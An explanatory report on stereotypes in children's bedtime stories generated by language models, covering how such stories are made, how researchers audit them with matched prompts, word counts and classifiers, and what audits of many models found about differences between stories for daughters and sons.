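# Bias and Stereotypes in Children's Stories That Parents Generate with Language Models

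## How parents came to generate stories with language models

Parents can now type a sentence into a chatbot and get a bedtime story to read aloud, with their own child as the hero. Some began doing this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The practice has since spread to Google's Gemini and to apps that only make storybooks, and some grandparents order printed copies as presents. Researchers have audited such stories by generating many from controlled prompts and measuring how they differ. The audits find stereotypes, or fixed beliefs about what members of a group are like or should do, based on gender, nationality, religion and class.

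*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) opens with a user who introduces himself as a Persian father and asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a bedtime story. The model writes "The Moon and the Little Star" for "my daughter" and "The Brave Little Sparrow" for "my son", though the two requests differ by only one word. A single pair proves little, because the same request produces a different story each time, but the way these models write explains how one word could change a whole story.

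### How a language model writes a story

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it repeatedly guess the next word and adjusting its internal numbers whenever the guess is off. A parents' guide from the fact-checking site PolitiFact reasonably calls these programs "prediction machines".

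To write a story, the model processes the parent's request (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word story takes at least several hundred draws. Many newer models write a plan first, and they generate it the same way.

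Every word of the prompt affects each of those draws. If the prompt contains "daughter", some opening words become slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The effect then compounds. For example, a title that mentions the moon makes stars and night skies more likely in the first paragraph. A cue is a word that gives the model information about the family, such as "daughter" or "Egyptian".

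Each draw depends partly on a setting called temperature, which a 2026 University of Washington news release describes as "essentially the degree of randomness in the generated text". If the temperature is *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the story has reached "there was once a little" and the model gives "rabbit" 50%, "fox" 30% and "dragon" 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "rabbit" rises to 66% and "dragon" falls to 11%, so the stories become more alike. At 2, "rabbit" falls to 42% and "dragon" rises to 26%.

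The story a particular family gets is random, but any bias in the model's probabilities will show up across thousands of families' stories. Audits therefore repeat their prompts. Rooein and colleagues, for example, ran each of theirs five times at a temperature of 1. The bias's persistence across random samples may also explain why University of Washington researchers found that varying the temperature made little difference overall to their results in a study of talking-animal stories.

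After this training, a model can only continue text. Given "Write a bedtime story for my daughter", it might add a second request, as if continuing a list of classroom exercises. Post-training makes it answer requests instead. Developers train the model on examples of requests with good replies, then have people, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two replies, and adjust the model toward the preferred ones. A chatbot's stories therefore depend partly on the text it learned from and partly on the tastes of whoever rated its answers.

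Talking story devices existed before parents began generating stories with language models. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies of large language models (LLMs) in family learning in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*. They report that older conversational systems usually matched a child's speech to a list of expected phrases and returned a reply that a designer had written in advance. When a parent generates a story with a language model, nobody has seen the text until it appears on the parent's screen.

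### From chatbots to storybook apps

In June 2023, Nabiha Syed, chief executive of the news site The Markup, described an early example of a parent generating stories with a language model. Her three-year-old liked a new story every night and one evening demanded a "chat story" from her phone. His teacher had been making stories for the class with ChatGPT. Syed began typing in a few nouns and a style to imitate, and her son's favourite prompt asked the chatbot to imitate *The Little Engine That Could* in a story about the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021. She kept facts about him out of her prompts to protect his privacy.

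Google turned the practice of generating children's stories into a product in August 2025 with Gemini Storybook, which produces a ten-page illustrated book with read-aloud narration. *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (Yawili, 2025) announced that it was available in more than 45 languages and offered sample prompts. One asks for a story to teach a seven-year-old boy to be kind to his little brother, with an elephant as the main character because the boy loves elephants. Audits differ in whether they vary the recipient of the story, here the boy, or its protagonist, here the elephant. Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025) suggests a book "for my 2 and 4 yo daughters" that explains a parent's career from an uploaded résumé and photo. Both sample prompts give the children's ages and sex. At launch, Google limited storybooks to users aged 18 and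 over.

Dedicated apps routinely collect personal details about the child. DreamStories, according to GamesBeat's *DreamStories reinvents storybooks your own kids as AI-generated characters*, uses a chat to collect "a few details about your child" and then fits an illustrated story to the child's age and interests. Parents can also upload pictures and include other family members and pets as characters. *Cuki ajándéknak tűnik, de a gyerek fotója is kell hozzá* (2026), from the Hungarian site Képernyőidő, reports that such services ask for the child's name, age and family stories, and very often for good photographs of the child's face. Some generators also offer character profiles and plot templates, according to Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* (2026).

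None of these accounts mentions a question about ethnicity or religion. Parents instead reveal this information through a name, a face in a photograph, or a remark they volunteer. In Axios' *Burned-out parents seek help from a new ally*, a father named Keith Foxx had ChatGPT write poems to encourage his teenage daughter, and when a draft didn't sound like him, he asked for a version for "an African-American dad". Rooein and colleagues add that newer systems use information about a user to shape later replies, so a cue can affect a story even if the parent leaves it out of the request.

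The adult who generates the story is not always a parent. In July 2026 WIRED reported on relatives who give children AI-generated books in which the children appear, often against the parents' wishes, and named Imagitime, StoryWonderBook and Childbook.ai among the services that cater to these relatives. One parent complained of a relative who bases plots on her outings with the child and uses the family's real first names, so that the child will "see her family reflected". A father of two in the Midwest said that both his children had received such a book from a friend or family member. Some grandparents use Gemini or ChatGPT instead of a specialist service, according to Myle, in *'Grandmaslop'*. A parent who reads one of these books aloud may not know what the prompt contained.

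### How many parents do this

No published survey appears to give the share of parents who have used a language model to generate a story for a child. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 measure how families use AI in general, and those figures are large.

The closest figure on parents' use comes from an undated YouGov survey of Americans, in which 27% of fathers and 19% of mothers said they would be likely to try an AI tool for bedtime stories. The survey measured willingness rather than use. It also asked about using a tool such as ChatGPT "to read a bedtime story", so a respondent could have pictured it reading an existing book aloud, such as *Goodnight Moon*, rather than generating a new story.

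Parents' general use of AI is much better documented than their use of it for stories. In April 2026, the children's hospital Lurie Children's surveyed 1,004 American parents for *AI and Parenting* and found that 81% had used AI to help with parenting. The five most common uses were health information (53%), meal planning, behaviour advice, homework, and planning activities and crafts (37%). Stories aren't among the five, so at most 37% chose them, if the survey offered them as an option at all. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and technology, reports that under half of parents use AI regularly, compared with more than two-thirds of kids and teens. Its research on the youngest children, summarised in Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025), found that nearly 30% of parents of children aged eight and under said their child had used AI for learning.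 That figure covers children's use, so it may not include parents who generate bedtime stories.

Some storybook services claim to have produced hundreds of thousands of books, as Macquarie University notes, but people also use these tools to self-publish and sell books, so the totals are weak evidence of how many families use them. *Biased Tales* says in its abstract that parents "increasingly rely" on language models for bedtime stories, but its introduction says more cautiously that "more and more parents" "may turn" to them. The evidence supports only the cautious wording. Some parents certainly generate stories this way, and Google expected enough of them to do so that it built a product.

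### Why parents do it

Tiredness is the most readily cited reason for generating stories, and critics of the practice acknowledge it too. Scary Mommy's *Grok Is Not An Author*, an opinion piece firmly against AI bedtime stories, begins with a worn-out parent whose child wants one more story, and who asks a bot for princesses and dragons "for a 7-year-old girl". Alicia Robinson, a Chicago mother of two interviewed in Braun-Silva's *From story time to stress relief* (2025), lists bedtime stories alongside emails to teachers and birthday parties, and calls AI "a parenting assistant who never sleeps". Reading aloud has also lost some of its appeal. In a HarperCollins survey that Fortune reported on in 2025, fewer than half of parents with children under 13 called it fun, and 41% of those with a child of four or under read to that child frequently, down from 64% in 2012. The survey figures cover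 reading in general and don't show that parents are turning to chatbots instead.

Some children want a story that no shop sells, and parents have always made up stories for them. Rooein and colleagues point out that personalised stories are by nature not available ready-made. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Braun-Silva that parents co-write stories with ChatGPT around their children's favourite animals or themes. Syed's son wanted novelty above all. The Guardian's *‘My son genuinely believed it was real’* (2025) reports that some parents also expect personalised stories to spark a child's imagination.

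A third reason is that published books may have no family like the child's own. Parents rarely say this outright in the press coverage, but several come close. The co-creator of DreamStories, a Portuguese man married to a Swede in an English-speaking household, presents the app's adaptability as its great advance. A parent writing for Early Childhood Matters uses a model to generate stories that draw on the Tao Te Ching and Rumi's poems, to pass on a spiritual outlook to a young son. The relative in WIRED's report wanted a child to see her own family in a story, whatever the child's parents thought of the method.

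Parents who want a story about a child like their own have to tell the model who the family is. For example, a parent who wants a heroine like their Muslim daughter has to describe her in words that audits have found to change the plot. A tired parent who types "a story about a fox" gives the model almost no such cues.

### The case for concern

Rooein and colleagues set out the worry in the second section of *Biased Tales*, in a few dense paragraphs that run several points together. Separated, they come to four claims:

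1. The stories that language models write for children carry stereotypes.
2. The models amplify those stereotypes, so that they come out stronger than in a human or real-world point of comparison.
3. A parent who generates a story alone lacks the judgement that professionals can apply to a text, and so is less able to recognise and control the bias in it.
4. Young children are affected by the stereotypes in the stories they hear.

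The first and fourth claims are enough to justify some concern. If the stories contain stereotypes and children absorb them, parents have reason to care. But published children's books contain stereotypes too, so an argument against generated stories in particular needs the second or third claim. The second is that models write more stereotypically than human authors do. The third is that generated stories lack a safeguard that published books have, which could be true even if the second is false.

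The claims also differ in their support. Rooein and colleagues support the first with their own collection of 5,531 stories from three models, generated with prompts that varied the child's gender and the parent's role, nationality, ethnicity and religion. They take a broad view of bias, with examples from earlier writing on children's media that include villains drawn in dark colours, disabled characters with no role in society, and ethnic groups shown as lazy. They also acknowledge that the biases behind a stereotype are not always negative. For the claim about amplification, they cite three earlier studies of language models and text. They cite no study for the third claim, but add later in the paper that implicit bias is harder for "non-attentive parents" to detect than openly toxic content, which was very rare in their stories.

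Rooein and colleagues base the fourth claim on writing about child development and education. They quote a description of young children as still "negotiating, constructing and re-constructing multiple identities", and infer that this makes them more vulnerable to biased messages and also more receptive to good portrayals of their own and other cultures.

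## What counts as a stereotype in a children's story

The claim that generated stories contain stereotypes could mean four things. Suppose a model writes a thousand bedtime stories for daughters and a thousand for sons. The two sets may differ, for instance if the daughters' stories mention the moon more often. The difference may match a known stereotype, such as braver heroes in the sons' stories. The stories may narrow what one group of children hears about, so that almost no daughter gets a heroine who builds a boat or wins an argument. Finally, the stories may harm someone.

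People use the word "bias" for differences between stories, matches with stereotypes, narrowing, and harm, but each needs different evidence. A computer can establish a difference by counting words. To show that the difference matches a stereotype, a researcher also needs a description of the stereotype. Showing narrowing requires looking at what the characters do, and showing harm usually requires studying people. One doesn't guarantee another. For example, a model that gave every daughter a story about otters would narrow what daughters hear without matching any stereotype.

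Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) draw most of these distinctions in *Once Upon a Bias*, their audit of bedtime stories from 16 models. They write that their word counts can show differences and matches with stereotypes, but that showing narrowing would take more evidence. They add that their results don't establish psychological harm to children.

### Harm to whom

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that researchers often did not make clear what they meant by the word. In 32% of the papers, researchers gave no apparent ethical reason for their concern. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

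An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. A bedtime story doesn't distribute resources or opportunities, so any direct harm it does is representational.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms such as stereotyping as harmful in their own right, because language is one of the ways people pass on beliefs about groups and keep social hierarchies in place. By that standard, a story that stereotypes girls as gentle princesses is harmful whether or not a girl who hears it later decides against applying to study engineering. In 16% of the papers they reviewed, they found an immediate harm such as stereotyping named alongside a distant one such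 as a lost job, often with no measurement of the distant one.

If a demeaning portrayal is harmful in itself, as that recommendation implies, an audit can establish harm without studying any children. Stories in which girls are always gentle and never clever may wrong girls as a group, even if the only listener is a boy. Whether the stories change the child who hears them is a separate question of fact that the definition doesn't settle.

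### Warmth and competence

Blodgett and colleagues describe stereotyping as spreading negative generalisations about a group. Much of what worries people about children's stories doesn't obviously fit this description, since words like "gentle" and "loving" are compliments. Psychologists have an account of stereotypes that explains how they can include compliments.

*Biased Tales*, by Rooein and colleagues, draws on the Stereotype Content Model, in which people judge groups by warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can carry out what it intends). A group can rank high on one and low on the other, so praise for a girl's kindness can accompany low expectations of what she can do. Blodgett and colleagues mention a related "double bind" in which people like women who succeed at stereotypically male tasks less than they like similarly successful men.

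Auditors also use a related pair of terms, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "brave" and "lead", are about acting, achieving and deciding. Communion words, such as "kind" and "share", are about warmth and relationships. The familiar gender stereotype associates men with agency and women with communion. Muthukumarana and colleagues also counted words in finer categories, splitting warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness.

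Children may not share adults' stereotypes. Rooein and colleagues cite research in which children saw jobs that adults consider low in status, such as truck driving, quite differently. An auditor who marks down a story because its hero drives a truck may be objecting to a slight that a four-year-old wouldn't notice.

### The matched-prompt test

The basic tool of an audit is the matched-prompt test. The researcher writes a prompt, makes a copy that changes only "daughter" to "son", generates many stories from each, and compares the two sets. Any consistent difference between them must then come from the changed word.

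Muthukumarana and colleagues used one template for all their prompts. A narrator introduces themselves, says the story is for a female or male child, mentions that the family descends from "a rich culture" in some country, and asks for 100 to 200 words. Using 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators (from mother to family doctor), two genders and five repeats gives 67,200 stories, of which they kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed attempts.

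A matched-prompt test compares the model's stories for one child with its stories for another, so it avoids an argument about what the right answer would be. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that some people call any split between men and women biased unless it is fifty-fifty, while others compare the split with real-world figures. A census can supply those figures for pilots and nurses, but not for character traits. The test needs no outside figures, but this also means it can't show whether the model stereotypes more than human authors do.

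In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) show how chance alone can produce a stereotyped pair of responses. Adapting their example to stories, suppose a model writes about a garden half the time and a quest half the time, whatever the child's gender. In a quarter of pairs of stories for a daughter and a son, the daughter will get the garden and the son the quest, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

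They applied this measure to real ChatGPT requests, changing only the user's name, and had another model grade the pairs of replies. Story writing scored worst of the 66 tasks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model they tested, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes in stories was above 2%, and for the five newer models it was below 1% on every task. A parent's first name is a much weaker cue than "my daughter", so these low rates are weak evidence about requests that mention the child's gender.

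At first, Eloundou and colleagues told the grading model which reply had gone to which gender, and it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same verdict on the same two replies even when they swapped the genders. They fixed this by hiding the genders and asking the model to work out which reply was the stereotypical one for a woman.

Human readers can make the same mistake. GPT-4o gave the Persian father two titles, one with a moon and star for his daughter and one with a sparrow for his son. Rooein and colleagues say the moon and star present the daughter as small and shiny, while the sparrow emphasises the son's boldness. If the titles had been swapped, a critic could have complained that the model associates boys with outer space and girls with a small, plain bird.

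### Hard cases

Muthukumarana and colleagues judge differences by the principle that, if the parent hasn't said what the child likes, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. A parent who writes "daughter" has identified the listener but hasn't said whether she likes astronomy or looking after animals, and the model shouldn't infer that from her gender.

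The principle is sensible for bedtime stories, even though gender does carry some information about taste. If more girls than boys enjoy stories about flowers, a model that guesses flowers for a daughter will please more families than one that ignores the word "daughter". Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this case for personalising by group. Some users even prefer it. In-Mind describes a test of career recommendations in which people rated suggestions that went against gender stereotypes significantly worse than suggestions that fitted them. But a parent who wants flowers can say so in one word, and if the model always guesses flowers, the girls who would prefer volcanoes get the wrong story every night.

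If a girl asks for flowers and her parent types that preference into the prompt, a flower in the story follows the request. Her story should be compared with one for a boy who also asked for flowers, and his should have as many flowers as hers and be no more adventurous. A flower that nobody requested is stronger evidence of a stereotype. In Rooein and colleagues' stories, "flower" was the word most strongly associated with daughters, even though the prompts mentioned no interests. The association was weak, with a correlation of 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

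A dragon in a story for a Chinese family is harder to judge. Parents usually write "daughter" just to say who the story is for, but a parent who adds that the family is Chinese probably wants that to show somewhere in the story, and a dragon is a fair guess. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups differently is often right. As an example of a model failing to do so, they cite Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard tests) of bias in language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. By that standard, the ideal model would write the same stories for a Chinese family and a Chilean one.

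The dragon becomes a problem through repetition. If nearly every story for a Chinese family contains one, a child who would love a story about trains is unlikely to get it. The dragon is also harder to defend when the parent never mentioned the family's background and the chatbot inferred it from a surname in its memory. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity on purpose or revealed it through incidental cues, and that the replies obscured this influence.

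God in a story for a religious family looks more like a stated preference than a stereotype. In Rooein and colleagues' stories, the word "Allah" had a correlation of 0.86 with Muslim prompts, and a father who begins his prompt with "I am a Muslim" has little reason to object to that. Leaving God out of every such story might well be worse. But Muslim children also lose teeth and fear the dark, and if their stories are only about faith, they hear about less of life than other children do, even though each story respects their religion.

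The principle forbids only systematic restriction, so one princess story for one daughter can't violate it, though nine hundred princess stories out of a thousand could. This distinction also matters within a single family, because a child who hears a story from the same app every night for a year gets a fair sample of what the model tends to write.

All of these judgements depend on values. Wang and colleagues call a test descriptive if it has a factual answer and normative if it rests on a stated value. A correlation test records an association without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Comparing the words in daughters' and sons' stories is a correlation test until somebody adds a value, as Muthukumarana and colleagues do with their principle. Someone who rejects that principle can accept all of their numbers and still deny that there is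 a problem.

### Counting words

The simplest measure is the rate at which words from a fixed list appear. Muthukumarana and colleagues used lists of agency and communion words that psychologists had compiled, and left out negated uses, so that "was not brave" doesn't count as bravery. Their main results show how the arithmetic works:

| | Daughters | Sons | Log ratio, sons to daughters | Change |
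|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency words per 1,000 | 32.14 | 34.88 | +0.082 | +8.5% |
| Communion words per 1,000 | 49.33 | 46.00 | −0.069 | −6.7% |
| Agency words per communion word | 0.65 | 0.76 | +0.151 | +16.3% |

The log-rate ratio is the natural logarithm of the sons' rate divided by the daughters' rate. For agency, ln(34.88/32.14) = 0.082. Reversing the logarithm gives e^0.082 = 1.085, so the sons' stories have 8.5% more agency words. A log-rate ratio of zero means no difference. Researchers like logarithms because swapping sons and daughters changes only the sign, to −0.082, whereas the percentage would change from 8.5% more to 7.9% less. The ratios in the table compare sons with daughters only within the same combination of model, narrator and country, but this adjustment barely changes them.

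The agency-to-communion balance is the agency row minus the communion row, or 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151. This means that the sons' stories have 16.3% more agency words for each communion word. A positive balance can come from more agency words, fewer communion words, or both. With GPT-4.1 it shifted almost entirely because the sons' stories had fewer communion words, and with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, because they had more agency words. Communion words still outnumber agency words in both sets, so a positive balance doesn't mean that the sons' stories are cold.

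These differences are too small for a parent to notice in any one story. A 150-word story would have about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter. Large percentages, on the other hand, can make a difference seem bigger than it is. Career words were 112% more common in the sons' stories, but the list had only eight entries and produced 320 matches in more than 62,000 stories.

A more serious worry is that the counts may not measure what readers notice. They cover every word in the story, so a brave wolf raises the agency count even if the heroine hides under the bed. To check, Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 matched pairs of stories. The reviewers agreed with one another fairly well. Their warmth ratings correlated with the communion counts (0.67), but their agency ratings correlated only weakly with the agency counts (0.25, which could be chance). The check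 was small, and all three reviewers were young engineers from one country. Even so, it makes the 8.5% figure poor evidence that sons get more active heroes, though the figure is still good evidence about vocabulary.

### Guessing the child from the text

Searching for words from a list can only find the words someone thought to include. Rooein and colleagues tried a more open-ended method. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to predict from a story's text whether the prompt had said "daughter", "son" or "child". The program gave each word a weight, which was higher if the word was frequent in that story and rare in the others, and learned which weights went with which prompt. On stories it hadn't trained on, it was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always choosing the most common answer.

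So the stories differ by gender, but the accuracy doesn't show how. Rooein and colleagues mention removing only "girl", "boy" and "child" before the test. If "she" and "he" stayed in, the program could have got much of its accuracy from pronouns, and calling a heroine "she" is not a stereotype. Ethnicity, where accuracy reached 85.2% against 16.7%, presents the same problem because names such as "Kofi" and "Ling" indicate ethnicity. A classifier is a good way to detect a difference, but someone still has to read the stories to judge whether it is a stereotype.

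### Why standard tests miss stereotypes in stories

Developers have usually checked for bias with short questions, which take much less work than thousands of stories. Google and Anthropic have reported results on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark in which a model reads about two people and answers a question such as which of them is bad at maths. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short test of this general kind predicts how models behave in realistic tasks.

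In its short test, one study gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. Its realistic tasks included writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the same occupation. The study used 40 occupations, generated at least 30 stories for each, and classed a story as male if most of its gendered pronouns were male. It then scored each model on how far it was from an even split, how much it leaned towards men overall, and how closely it matched occupational stereotypes.

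Models can rank differently on these scores. In an example with only nurses and pilots, a model whose nurses are 90% women and whose pilots are 90% men scores 0.8 for distance from an even split, 0 for lean towards men and 0.8 for stereotype. A model that makes every character male scores 1 for each of the first two but 0 for stereotype, which is a perfect score even though its stories include no women.

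Lum and colleagues compared how the models ranked on the short test with how they ranked on each realistic task. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For bedtime stories, the correlations were −0.07 for distance from an even split, 0.57 for lean and 0.36 for stereotype. Across all three realistic tasks they averaged 0.12. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, as bedtime stories had a correlation of only 0.04 with user personas (sketches of imaginary customers) and 0.06 with exercises for people learning English. An earlier version of *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) also tried a question with two possible answers, which asked whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to the physician or the secretary, but this predicted results on the realistic tasks no better.

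The comparison with the short test covered only seven models, all now old. With so few models, a correlation of 0.57 could easily be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a moderate real link. Lum and colleagues looked at only one kind of stereotype and didn't test BBQ itself. Their study doesn't prove that short tests are useless, but developers still have no good reason to assume that a model that shows little bias on a benchmark writes fair bedtime stories, so auditors have to test the stories themselves.

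Toxicity filters are poorly suited to detecting stereotypes in children's stories. They score a text for abusive or hostile language, but these stereotypes mostly come in pleasant words, such as "gentle" and "flower", which a filter correctly scores low. Rooein and colleagues' stories averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is reassuring only about insults and threats. A filter also scores one story at a time, so it cannot detect differences between stories for daughters and stories for sons. If a group is missing from the stories, the filter has no text about that group to score.

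Filters can even penalise a story that contains no stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. A story in which a grandmother speaks African-American English, as the child's own grandmother does, could therefore score worse than one with a helpless princess.

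## How stories written for daughters differ from stories written for sons

Two large audits have compared stories for daughters with stories for sons. Rooein and colleagues tested three models from 2024, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. They found more about the hero's looks in daughters' stories and more about courage in sons'. Muthukumarana and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest being Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found more words about friendliness in daughters' stories and more about assertiveness in sons'. Neither audit examined plots, but a few much smaller studies have.

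### Three models from 2024

Rooein and colleagues used short prompts like those a parent might type, such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." They varied the parent (mother, father or parent) and the child (daughter, son or child). Most prompts also gave the parent one of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities or six religions. Including the prompts that gave no background, there were 41 variations in background and 369 prompts in total. They generated five stories per prompt with each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B (a small model from Meta) and Mixtral (from Mistral). After they dropped four stories that weren't in English, 5,531 remained.

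Only 135 of those stories came from prompts with no nationality, ethnicity or religion, and every prompt in the later audit includes a country. Parents probably very often ask for a bedtime story for their daughter without mentioning the family's background, but the two audits include only about 45 stories for daughters and 45 for sons written without those details.

Rooein and colleagues calculated how strongly each word's presence in a story correlated with the child's gender. "Flower" (0.15), "garden" (0.14) and "love" (0.13) were associated with daughters. The word most strongly associated with sons was "set" (0.11), followed by "wisdom" (0.09) and "dragon" (0.08). "Set" may appear more often in stories for sons because their heroes set off on journeys, but the word has other uses, such as describing a sunset.

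These correlations are easier to judge as percentages. If half of all the stories mentioned a flower, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that about 61% of daughters' stories did, compared with 45% of the rest. If a tenth of all the stories had a dragon, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 13% of sons' stories had one, compared with 8% of the rest.

The differences are clearer in how the stories describe the protagonist. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest. The researchers sorted the resulting 2,536 different attributes into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other. The two people's lists scored 84.5 out of 100 for similarity of meaning to each other, and 75.5 when compared with GPT-4o's. This test is lenient because lists of different compliments can be quite close in meaning. GPT-4o also annotated many stories that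 it had written.

The attributes most strongly associated with each gender were:

| Model | Daughters | Sons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | smile, hair, eyes, heart, light, golden | adventurous, curious, brave, eager, courageous, determined |
| Llama 3 8B | gentle, hair, kind, black, beautiful, bright | brave, young, adventurous, courageous, curious, determined |
| Mixtral | beautiful, hair, eye, hearted, loving, smile | curious, young, respected, respectful, brave, thoughtful |

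For all three models, the list of words correlated with stories for daughters includes "hair", and the list for sons includes "brave" and "curious". GPT-4o's list for sons contains only character traits, while at least half of its list for daughters is about the face. The correlations are modest, and the highest is 0.26, for "gentle" and "hair" in Llama 3's stories.

Princesses also appeared more often in stories for daughters, and "princess" was the word that most distinguished GPT-4o's stories for them, with a correlation of 0.27. This may explain why 7.8% of daughters' stories across the three models had a wealthy setting, compared with 3.4% of sons' stories. Daughters' stories were more often set in magical places (20% compared with 15%), and sons' stories were more often set in the mountains (24% compared with 19%).

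In a study by Rooein and colleagues, the stories that language models generated for daughters were slightly more alike than those for sons. The researchers used a program that turns each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the stories for each group were. Average similarity was 52% for daughters' stories, compared with 48% for sons' stories and for those requested for a "child". The gap appeared in all three models: 60% against 55% for GPT-4o, 56% against 50% for Llama 3, and 50% against 47% for Mixtral. The researchers describe such differences as minimal and pass over this one. The gap is small but consistent, and a daughter who hears a generated story every night would get slightly less variety than her brother.

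The classifier that predicted the child's gender from the text was correct for 66.0% of GPT-4o's stories, 58.9% of Llama 3's and 56.3% of Mixtral's.

### The 55% figure

The headline result of the 2024 audit is that appearance-related attributes increase by 55.26% when the protagonist is a girl. Rooein and colleagues give this number in their abstract and conclusion but don't show how they computed it, and no table or formula in the paper produces it. The abstract compares girl protagonists with boy protagonists, but the conclusion compares stories written for girls with stories written for boys. The figure has no margin of error, and despite its two decimal places it could rest on a small count, since a rise from 38 attributes to 59 would give the same percentage.

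The paper reports that physical traits made up 12.7% of all the protagonists' attributes. If that were also the average for girls and boys, a 55% increase would put looks at about 10% of a boy's attributes and 15% of a girl's. Most of a heroine's attributes would still concern her feelings, mind and morals.

The direction of the result is much more believable than its exact size. The lists from all three models show a difference in the same direction, and so does older work. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in generated animal stories, reports that Lucy and Bamman found the same pattern in stories by GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. GPT-3 mainly described feminine characters by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power.

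### Sixteen models and 62,873 stories

Muthukumarana and colleagues didn't measure appearance. They counted words about character and found 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words in sons' stories. Agency and communion are broad categories, and the narrower ones show better where the differences lie:

| Words about | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
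|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |

A 150-word story for a son would have about 2.9 assertiveness words and 4.8 sociability words, compared with about 2.5 and 5.7 in a story of the same length for a daughter.

The table counts only words for the positive end of each trait, such as being moral or sociable. The models seem to make daughters' stories friendlier but not more virtuous, since words about moral goodness were slightly more common in the sons' stories. Words about immorality were also 19.0% more common in the sons' stories. That could mean these stories have more villains and conflict, but a word count can't confirm it.

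#### Differences between models

Fifteen of the 16 models used more agency words per communion word in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The other, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced too few usable stories to compare. The average difference was 16.3%. Mistral 7B had the smallest, 2.5%, which could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the audit, had the largest, about 49%, so the gap may not shrink as models improve.

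The choice of model affects the vocabulary far more than the child's gender does. In daughters' stories, agency words ranged from 16.88 per 1,000 words for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 45.55 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The average for sons' stories was 34.88, so Gemma's stories for daughters use more agency words than the average story for sons, but fewer than Gemma's stories for sons.

Measuring a gap of this size takes many stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues generated five batches from each model, each with up to 420 stories for daughters and 420 for sons. With GPT-4.1, the difference in agency words per communion word was about 12% in one batch and 2% in another. It was positive in all five batches, as it was for all 15 models. A comparison of only twenty stories for each gender could easily find no gap, or one in the opposite direction.

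The pattern also held for every country named in the prompts, but its strength varied. Sons' stories had 16% more agency words than daughters' stories when the family came from Iran and 0.4% more when it came from the Philippines. They had 13% fewer communion words for Japan and 2% fewer for India. These figures measure how models respond to a country's name, so they aren't evidence about how families there raise their children.

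#### When the father tells the story

The narrator's gender made little difference to the broad categories. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared four pairs of narrators: mother and father, grandmother and grandfather, older sister and older brother, and aunt and uncle. Sons' stories had 7.5% more agency words than daughters' when the narrator was female and 9.6% more when the narrator was male. Chance could explain the difference between the two figures.

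Sociability was the clearest exception. Sons' stories had 11% fewer sociability words than daughters' when the narrator was female, and 18% fewer when the narrator was male. The widest gap the paper reports for a single narrator was 22%, for fathers, compared with 9% for grandmothers. With all models weighted equally, stories from fathers to sons had the most agency words of the four parent-child combinations (35.5 per 1,000), and stories from mothers to daughters had the most communion words (50.6). On average, a father who asks for a story for his son gets less friendly wording than he would for his daughter, even though he gave the model no reason for this except who they both are.

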